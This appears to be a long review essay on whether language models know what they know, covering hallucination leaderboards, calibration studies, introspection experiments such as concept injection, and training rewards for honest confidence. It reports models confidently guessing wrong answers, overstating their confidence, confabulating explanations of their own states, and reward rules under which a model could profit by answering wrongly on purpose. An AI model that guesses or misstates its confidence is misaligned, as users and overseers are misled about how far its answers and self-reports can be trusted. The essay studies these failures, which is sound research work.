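| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |
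| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers and the most wrong ones. Carbon gives about seven fewer right answers than Opus 5.5 and about 13 fewer wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Carbon is probably the better choice for someone who will act on the answers without checking them, but someone who can easily check every answer might prefer Fable.

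Carbon must be declining mainly the questions it would have got wrong, so its low rate reflects self-knowledge and not just caution. About 93% of the answers it gives are right. If it declined questions at random, it would also get about 93% on the whole test if it answered every question, but the most accurate model gets only 68%.

A low rate is much less impressive without high accuracy, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The lowest rate on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

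The best results have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, it found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. When GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, at 57%, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate as 17%, for Grok 4.20. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. This suggests that what changed most was when the model answers, rather than how much it knows.

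GPT-6.2's rate of 59%, compared with 51% for GPT-6, does not show that the newer model guesses more. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell as a result.

OpenAI publishes its own "hallucination rate", and its numbers are far lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that the rate in the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. Astra did better than Sol in both OpenAI's and Artificial Analysis's results. But hallucination rates depend on the questions asked and the denominator used, and a reader who compared Astra's 2% with Carbon's 11% would draw the wrong conclusion about which model guesses less.

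### Models and people on the same tasks

Steyvers and Peters see considerable similarity between people and models. Both tend to be overconfident, and on the same task, people's confidence and models' confidence can distinguish right answers from wrong ones about equally well. They cite Cash and colleagues, who compared people with early versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku on tasks that included predicting American football results, answering trivia questions and recognising sketches.

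On some tasks, such as the football predictions, the models' sensitivity was better than people's. Liu and colleagues caution that such experiments often use fewer than 50 questions. Football is also an odd test of self-knowledge, because a forecaster who knows which games are more one-sided can give sensible confidence ratings from knowledge of football alone.

Cash and colleagues found a larger difference between people and models when they asked for estimates after the task as well as before it. People who had done badly usually lowered their estimates, while the models often did not. Gemini, for example, predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised about 14. People probably notice that they are struggling during a task, even when nobody marks their answers, but Gemini's estimate shows no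 sign of this.

Models also did badly at judgments of learning. Huff and Ulakçı found that people's judgments predicted memory performance much better than those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. All three models are several generations old, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result holds for newer ones. It is also unclear what the task means for a language model. People forget sentences they have just read, but a model can use any text still in its context window, so it has little opportunity to learn about its own forgetting.

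Prasad and Nguyen tested whether models adjust their confidence during a debate. Ten models from early 2025 or earlier, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, debated each other over three rounds and privately rated their own chances of winning. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to 100%. A total above 100% therefore showed overconfidence, and the researchers didn't have to judge who had argued better. Average confidence rose from 73% at the start to 83% by the final round. In 62% of the debates, both sides put their own chances at 75% or more.

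When a model debated an identical copy of itself, its confidence that it would win rose from 64% to 75%. Even when the researchers told it that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, its confidence rose to 57%. The debating role may explain part of the rise, since a debater trying to win has reason to sound sure. But the rise is hard to justify as an estimate of the model's chances, because good opposing arguments should sometimes make it less confident.

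Steyvers and Peters report that recent models convert expressions of uncertainty such as "likely" into numbers much as people do on average. Models are worse than people at separating someone else's uncertainty from their own opinion. If a speaker says that a claim is probably true, a model's own opinion of the claim affects its estimate of what the speaker believes more than a person's opinion would.

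The evidence suggests that people and older models judge their own answers roughly equally well on some short tasks, and that people are better at learning from their own performance. There is much less evidence about how people compare with the models of late 2026. AA-Omniscience has the most recent results, but its leaderboard has no human scores, and a person would decline most of its specialist questions.

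### Why the results conflict

Some researchers conclude that models know what they know, while others conclude that they lack metacognition altogether. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure a model's confidence. Liu and colleagues cite M-ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05 for token probabilities and 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence. The first range comes from small open models and the second from a group that includes GPT-5.2, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap.

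Stated confidence loses information partly because models use few numbers. Dai, whose work Liu and colleagues describe, found that more than 75% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave consistently better M-ratios with the same models and questions.

The wording of the options can affect a model's confidence almost as much as whether its answer is right. In Nazzal's analysis of the 108 trials that had a right answer, gpt-4.1-nano's confidence was about 5 points higher when it answered correctly than when it didn't. Naming the two diagnoses instead of labelling them with letters lowered its confidence by almost 4 points, although this change had nothing to do with the patient.

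Difficulty explains many of the conflicting results on calibration. Nazzal's models were underconfident on cases that were easy for them. GPT-5.5 and gpt-4.1-nano had nearly the same average confidence, 79% and 78%, although one was right every time and the other was not. A model that usually reports something between 70% and 90% will look underconfident on an easy test and overconfident on a hard one. Liu and colleagues similarly note that large models tend to be overconfident mainly on difficult tasks, while small ones are overconfident on most tasks. This looks much like the hard-easy effect in people, and it makes a single test weak evidence of a model's calibration in general.

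The choice of measure also contributes to the conflicting results. Liu and colleagues report that an earlier study by Cacioli compared four open models and found that ranking them by AUROC gave exactly the reverse of their order by M-ratio.

Studies also differ in what they require a model to recognise. Griot and colleagues concluded that language models lack essential metacognition for medical reasoning. Their test, MetaMedQA, includes questions that are malformed, concern invented medical concepts or omit the correct option, so a model has to recognise when no available answer is right. Nazzal's cases test only whether a model can judge how strongly the evidence supports one of two real diagnoses. The two studies do not contradict each other, because a model could lower its confidence sensibly when a test result is missing and still choose a treatment for a disease that does not exist.

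A model's self-knowledge also varies by subject. Cacioli found that 12 of the 20 models had different profiles on different tasks. GLM-5 withdrew right and wrong answers equally often when judging factual claims, but had a withdraw delta of 59 points on questions about social understanding. It made only about five mistakes on the social questions, so some of these differences must be noise. Still, the 12 changes of profile are a reason not to give a model a single grade for self-knowledge, just as Mazancieux and colleagues' results are for people.

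Many studies find that larger models have better calibration and sensitivity, and Steyvers and Peters treat this as the general pattern. Cacioli's results vary by model family. On the task designed to test confidence in factual claims, as model size increased, the withdraw delta rose from 17 to 28 points in the GPT-5.4 family, stayed at 17 or 18 in Google's Gemma family, and fell from 30 to 11 in Alibaba's Qwen family. The largest Qwen model was specialised for programming, so its different training could partly explain the fall. Liu and colleagues add that the evidence for improvement with size comes mostly from very small models and from commercial ones whose size is secret, with little in between.

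Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Sha and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues summarise, found that this raised accuracy but made it harder for models to judge their own answers. In some families, the smallest reasoning model had the highest sensitivity. Training a small model to imitate a large model's reasoning also reduced the small model's sensitivity. All of these experiments used tasks in which models manipulate digits, so the results may not apply to factual questions or medical advice.

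Cacioli's battery covers a wider range of questions and allows two comparisons between a model that reasons at length and one that does not. The Qwen 80B model with long reasoning ranked fourth for accuracy and the version without it ranked twelfth, but the reasoning version's average withdraw delta was under 2 points, compared with nearly 30 for the other. On the factual claims, DeepSeek's V3.2, without long reasoning, kept 98% of its answers, while R1, with long reasoning, withdrew almost all of its answers, so neither model's decisions help a user find the mistakes.

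Reasoning models differ in their training as well as in how much they write, so these pairs cannot show that longer reasoning caused the change. A better test would give one model the same hard questions with a short and a long reasoning limit, and compare its M-ratios. If the ratio fell as accuracy rose, the extra reasoning would be making the model more certain of its remaining mistakes.

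## Do models read their own states, or only judge which questions are hard?

A model can predict many of its mistakes just by recognising questions that are hard for nearly everyone, as people can when predicting what they will remember. That would have been enough to make the agent with the email handle check the directory. Park and colleagues point out that lower confidence on questions that look hard can make a model more reliable even if it reflects no self-knowledge.

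Self-knowledge in a stronger sense requires a model to have information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Philosophers call this privileged access. You can tell that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to watch you or ask. The test for privileged access in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) is whether a model reports an internal state more accurately than another model that has the same outside information.

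Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own sampling temperature. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that a different model could infer the temperature from the same prompt and sentence, and that self-reflection gave no advantage. A model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, so it was probably judging the text.

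### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted the opt-out tests used with animals, because models are trained on enough human writing about introspection to imitate it convincingly.

In the Delegate Game, a model first answers about 500 questions to set a baseline. It is then given the same questions in a new context and either answers each one or passes it to a teammate. The context includes the teammate's results on some other questions, so the model can estimate the teammate's accuracy. The aim is to maximize the team's correct answers. A model that can predict its own errors should delegate the questions it got wrong at baseline.

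A model could also succeed by delegating questions that look hard, so Ackerman calculated a partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer, which removes what other variables explain. These variables included the question's subject and length and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For models that reveal their token probabilities, Ackerman added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

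Many of the 17 models still showed a significant correlation, and newer models generally did better. But the highest correlation was 0.3, so baseline correctness explained at most 9% of the remaining variation in decisions. Few models showed the effect on all four question sets.

Baseline correctness is a crude measure of what a model knows, because an unsure model sometimes guesses right. Ackerman's second measure was the entropy of the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options at baseline:

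H = −Σ p_i log p_i.

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and highest when the options are equally likely. It predicted delegation better, with partial correlations of up to nearly 0.5. A model does not receive these probabilities as input, but a related signal earlier in the network could influence its decision.

Models made poor use of whatever signal they had. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. OpenAI's models were nearly always too reluctant to delegate. Several models also misjudged the difficulty of questions with numerical answers, delegating more of them although they had done better than average on them at baseline.

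### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict what it will say, which is different from predicting whether it will be right. The model is given a question it answered at baseline again, without its earlier answer. The prompt states, truthfully or not, that the earlier answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

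Any change of wording alters some answers, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the prompt says that the earlier response was lost. The score compares the share of answers that changed in the two versions:

normalised lift = (c_game − c_neutral) / (1 − c_neutral).

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 60% in the game, its lift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which is about the highest lift any model reached.

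Ackerman checked whether models could have changed their answers without predicting them, by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making their choices noisier. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these alternatives could explain. According to an interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, when GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it chose the option it had ranked second at baseline 57% of the time on science questions and 71% on factual ones. Choosing at random among the other three options would give 33%.

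Even so, the models do not seem to do what a person would. A person who knows what they would have said should switch every time, and even picking one of the four options at random would avoid the old answer 75% of the time. Every model fell well below 75%. Ackerman calls the ability "limited" because the effects are small, appear only in some contexts, and seem different in kind from human metacognition. Ackerman did not have people play the games, so the comparison with them rests on argument.

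### A sense of difficulty that models share

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models have knowledge of their own abilities that is specific to each model and doesn't depend on attempting the question. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, and compared the models' judgments with one another.

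Moran and Whiting first ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden scales behind many judgments. Suppose model A says yes to 90% of questions and model B to 50%, and A says yes to every question that B does. Both could be using the same scale of difficulty, with A more willing to say yes. But the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.33, because A says yes more often. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which is 1 for A and B. It assumes that each answer depends on whether a continuous signal passes a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the signals.

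For one set of general-knowledge questions, a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in these signals. Models largely agreed about which questions were hard, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. The pattern was weaker for the other knowledge questions and the legal questions, and mathematics and programming questions did not fit it. The statistical assumptions also failed on some of those tests, so the authors treat those results as exploratory.

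A shared scale might be the right one, since models also tend to fail the same questions. In the second step, Moran and Whiting therefore tested whether the more confident of two models does better on a question. They used Kendall's τ, which is 0 if the difference in confidence gives no information about the difference in performance, and 1 if the two always go together. The average was 0.037 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on Olympiad-level mathematics.

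Even these small values disappeared when the comparison included only models of similar accuracy. A strong model that usually answers yes and a weak one that usually answers no will produce a positive τ even if neither model's answers carry any information about individual questions.

One mathematics benchmark seemed to be an exception. Its average τ was 0.072, and the effect held up when the models compared were equally accurate. But it came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training, and the reasoning models were often solving the problem before saying whether they could solve it. Predicting success this way does not count as self-knowledge under Moran and Whiting's definition. It may still be useful to someone who wants an accurate prediction, though it takes about as much computation as answering the question.

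Moran and Whiting also used the average judgment of all the models to predict whether one model would be right. In six of seven comparisons, this consensus predicted better than the model's own judgment, sampled 20 times. On general knowledge, the AUROC for Claude 3 Haiku was 0.75 using the consensus and 0.62 using its own judgment, while for GPT-4o it was 0.75 using the consensus and 0.73 using its own. They conclude that Claude's self-assessments are just as likely to describe Gemini's performance as Claude's own. The consensus result supports this less strongly than the pairwise test does, because averaging many judgments cancels random errors, so the average could beat a model's own judgment even if that model had some private knowledge.

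### Do the two findings conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study controls for. Ackerman controlled for visible features and, for some models, for estimated difficulty for people. A model could still pass that test by knowing which questions are hard for language models in general, rather than for people. Moran and Whiting's comparison between models also controls for that shared knowledge, and it leaves almost no evidence that models read their own states.

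Their test could also miss a weak private signal, because it records a single yes or no for each question. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that counted features of the model's reasoning, such as the words "maybe" and "wait", predicted correctness better than the model's repeated yes-or-no judgments. Their result also doesn't apply to the Second Chance Game, which tests whether a model can anticipate its answer rather than whether it knows the answer is right.

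In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, contain information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. They then trained other probes to predict the same thing from a different model's activations. Across all questions, the probes that used the different model's activations mostly did as well as those that used the model's own.

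But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that detects whether a question is hard for one model will usually be right about the other. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine factual comparisons but no advantage in mathematics. This makes sense if recalling an obscure fact depends on what a particular model learned in training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself.

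The private signal was small. In a follow-up analysis of trivia questions on which models disagreed, the figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for predictions from Gemma's own activations and 0.50 for those from the best outside model. The main experiments used models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a probe can find information that the model itself never uses.

These studies are consistent with each other if a model's confidence mostly reflects how hard a question is for many models, plus a little private information about its own factual recall. If so, a user may learn more about whether an answer is correct from a stronger model than from the model that gave it. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did.

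### Predicting and explaining one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues directly tested for privileged access. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour, and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that this result satisfies the condition of privileged access, but note that the model might just run the computation it would use to answer, without representing anything about its own states.

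Not every study finds this advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the same design to test whether Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B could predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Training helped, but each model was no better at predicting itself than the other model was at predicting it. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped others predict their behaviour more than explanations from different models that had given the same answers. Some of that advantage could come from a model's access to its written reasoning, but it also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not write out such reasoning.

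Models can also report how they weigh the factors in a decision. Cash and Oppenheimer (2025), in *Worth the Weight*, had 436 people and several models choose between homes that differed in six ways, then state how much each factor had mattered. GPT-4o's statements matched its choices less closely than people's did, while those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at least as closely as people's. People do fairly well on this sort of task. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* found average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 between the weights people reported and those they had used.

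An accurate report of this kind does not by itself show privileged access. An observer could also estimate the weights from the choices, and so could a model with its earlier choices in context. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reduced this problem by training models to use randomly generated weights, which nobody could guess from common sense. The models reported these weights accurately, although they may have been recalling something stored in training rather than observing a decision as they made it. Further training in such reports also improved models' accounts of preferences that the study had not given them, raising the correlation between reported and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

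### Injecting a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model could report a change made directly to its internal state. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations after asking it to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a set of numbers that represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added these numbers to its activations, and asked whether it detected one.

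A trial counted as a success only if the model's answer was coherent and the model said it detected a thought and named the right concept before mentioning the word in any other way. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make it say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the result.

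Failures were much more common than successes. After Lindsey injected "ocean", for example, one response was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, two of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use. When Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply, Claude later called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. This suggests that Claude was checking its earlier activations as well as the text.

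Other researchers have since replicated the detection result in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts. At the best layers, a large Qwen model reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%, with no false alarms in 80 control trials. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If the models could sense what the injected thought was about, even their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

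The same injections also produced absurd answers. At one of the settings Lederman and Mahowald considered most reliable, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this, so they still think it detects something. They compare the models to people in Nisbett and Wilson's account of introspection, who notice that something has happened in their minds and then invent an explanation.

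*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces part of the detection process inside the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Many of the network's features each respond weakly to a disturbance, and together they suppress other features that normally lead the model to answer no when asked whether it detects a thought. Before post-training, Gemma answered yes about 40% of the time, whether or not there was a thought to detect. A small trained adjustment to the post-trained model's activations raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly found signs of detection in the internal probabilities of models that answered no.

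Singh and colleagues question whether the models in Lindsey's experiment detect the injection itself or only that they are in an unusual state. Every injection trial also puts the model in an unusual state, so either could explain a correct answer. The researchers added trials that manipulated the model only through its prompt, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when offered "manipulated by the prompt" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell prompt manipulation from injection.

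So the models may have noticed only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they do not conclude that models cannot introspect. They acknowledge that a system could monitor its states without knowing what caused them. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model knows that it has half-forgotten a fact, a much more ordinary state than having a concept added to its activations.

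### Are models just imitating people?

Models may simply have learned from human writing when people tend to express doubt, and do the same. If so, a model's confidence should follow what people find hard, even where the model's strengths differ from theirs. Ackerman's results partly support this. Estimates of how hard people would find the questions, combined with other visible features of the questions, often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own record did.

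However, imitating human writing cannot explain everything, because that writing contains no information about which concept a researcher has just injected or about weights a researcher chose at random.

The usual reply is that people also infer their confidence from cues, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind, so inference alone should not disqualify a model. This is a good reply to a demand for direct inspection of memory. Singh and colleagues set a higher standard by requiring that introspection in the strong sense involve a representation that is about another internal state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold could be perfectly accurate without meeting this standard. According to some philosophical theories, people do not meet it either, because they know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand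 others.

The source of the cue still matters. Anyone can see how long a question is, but how quickly an answer comes to me is evidence about my memory that you don't have. The entropy in Ackerman's experiment is a similar cue, since it comes from the model's own attempt at the question. But a cue from inside a model can still carry little information that other models lack, perhaps because models trained on similar text find similar questions easy. The same could be true of people who went to similar schools. Moran and Whiting did not give their test to people, so it does not show that people would do any better.

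## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know, and can training change it?

Language models have at least a rough sense of which questions are hard, yet they often answer hard questions with a confident guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. In their explanation, pretraining produces errors about facts that rarely appear in the training text, and the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing.

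### Errors about rare facts

During pretraining, a network can learn things that follow patterns, such as spelling and grammar, from examples. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the training text doesn't contain the date, the network can't infer it from the rest of the text.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are with a method based on Alan Turing's work. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources should be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. A model that has had only pretraining and imitates the text well will produce such statements about as often and get nearly all the dates wrong, so it should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which appear many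 times in the text.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an early version of this result. The 2025 paper extends it to models that can say "I don't know", and derives it from a more general bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The misclassification rate is measured on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and the rate is the share of statements classified wrongly. For facts that nobody could learn from the text, this share is close to one half, so the error rate is close to 1. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and |V|/|E| is small for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives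 to the statements classified as valid and how often those statements occur in the text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could reduce its loss just by rescaling those probabilities.

The bound is weak for a model with a large δ. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would imitate the training text very poorly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Post-training could teach a model to decline questions about rare facts, so its failure to do so needs a separate explanation.

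### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to choose methods that produce more guessing.

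The remedy they propose is to penalise mistakes and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). An agent that is 60% sure of the name behind an email handle would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should decline. At 80%, it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9.

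No single confidence threshold suits every use, because inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that the same model can guess in an exam but decline to answer elsewhere.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how grading affects a simple safeguard. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions, first normally and then with a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. The published scores imply these results:

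| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but it also lowered every model's accuracy score. A developer who cared mainly about accuracy would leave it out.

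Telling the models about the penalty also helped. With a penalty of 1 and no check, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero even though the question explained the scoring, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

### Objections to the incentive account

Incentives alone don't easily explain those negative scores, because the models had a stated reason to hold back and still answered too often. Training may have made guessing a habit that a prompt can't undo, or the models may be unable to tell which of their answers fall below the threshold. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

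Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Training text contains falsehoods, and a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. If both produce the same internal signal, the model has no way to tell which answers would incur the penalty.

Kalai and Vempala's theory also has difficulty explaining invented book and article references. They acknowledged that it gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more than once in the training text, and publications are usually mentioned several times. The 2026 paper attributes these errors to the network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. That may well be right, but then the bound on rare facts explains only some of the best-known hallucinations.

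The claim about leaderboards also rests more on argument than on experiment. The consistency check shows which version of a model each scoring rule favours, but not how much the rules have influenced developers. Developers have some freedom, since models that compete on the same leaderboards differ greatly in how often they guess. I find the account convincing on why guessing is hard to get rid of, but less so on how much a particular model guesses.

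### How rewards can damage calibration

Post-training often uses a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. Suppose people slightly prefer a confident tone, and the reward model learns to score the confident version of every reply slightly higher than the hedged version, whether or not the answer is right. Training on these scores then pushes the language model to sound sure of everything, even if its internal signals still distinguish good answers from doubtful ones.

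Automatic checks of whether an answer is correct don't reward any particular tone, but they also don't take the model's confidence into account. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used such checks to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. The trained model had a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is what we would see if it reported nearly 100% confidence every time, since it was wrong on 37% of the questions.

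Calibration error fell from 0.53 on the training task because the model got more answers right. But it rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and to subtract the squared error familiar from the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p − p(1 − p) = p². An honest model earns 0.81 on average for an answer that is 90% likely to be right and 0.25 for one that is 50% likely. It therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and reporting the true probability.

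With some other scoring rules that reward honest confidence, the model could score higher by being wrong on purpose. Suppose the reward replaced the squared error with the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with an honest 50% confidence would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0.

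This reward is closely related to the confidence thresholds. Score a right answer 1, declining t and a wrong answer 0, which creates the same incentives as the penalty rule. Let the model answer whenever its stated confidence is above t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

qc + (1 − q²)/2 = ½ × (1 + reward).

Training on the reward therefore prepares a model for all the thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over thresholds in this way.

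Damani and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the same model:

| | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with the squared error | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

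The new reward lowered accuracy by about one point on the training task and not at all elsewhere. It also improved sensitivity, so the model did more than lower all its confidence ratings. But an AUROC of 0.69 is still modest, and calibration was much worse on unfamiliar datasets than on the training task.

*ConfTuner* (2025) and *RL-ARC* (2026) adapt the idea. *ConfTuner* uses a version of the Brier score in ordinary fine-tuning to teach the model to put all its probability on the confidence value closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* also uses the confidence that the model states about its reasoning.

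### Training a model to report what it knows

Park and colleagues train a different skill, in which the model says in one conversation whether it knows the answer to a question and answers the question in a separate conversation. Ordinary training methods have difficulty with a reward that depends on both conversations, so the researchers use an evolution strategy. They make many copies of the model, add small random changes to each copy's weights, and test every copy on both questions. They then move the model's weights towards the changes that scored best, and repeat the process.

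A copy gets one point for answering correctly and another for accurately reporting whether it knows the answer. Without the point for correctness, a model could get full marks by answering every question wrongly and always saying it does not know.

Park and colleagues trained five small open models on English trivia questions. The models' type 2 d′, which measures how well a model's claims to know an answer separate its right answers from its wrong ones, rose from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. Without this training, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95. Type 2 d′ has the flaws that Fleming and Lau describe, but AUROC also rose in the three Qwen models.

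The improvement extended to other datasets and languages. It also appeared for invented facts that the researchers had taught a model beforehand, which makes it less likely that the model had only become better at judging which trivia questions people find difficult. The model could still have learned to recognise familiar material, which is a useful but imperfect sign that it knows the answer.

### Matching stated confidence to internal confidence

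A model's stated confidence may also differ from the confidence its behaviour implies. For instance, if a model gives the same answer in only half of its attempts, a stated confidence of 95% is too high. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train models to express confidence that matches their behaviour in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*.

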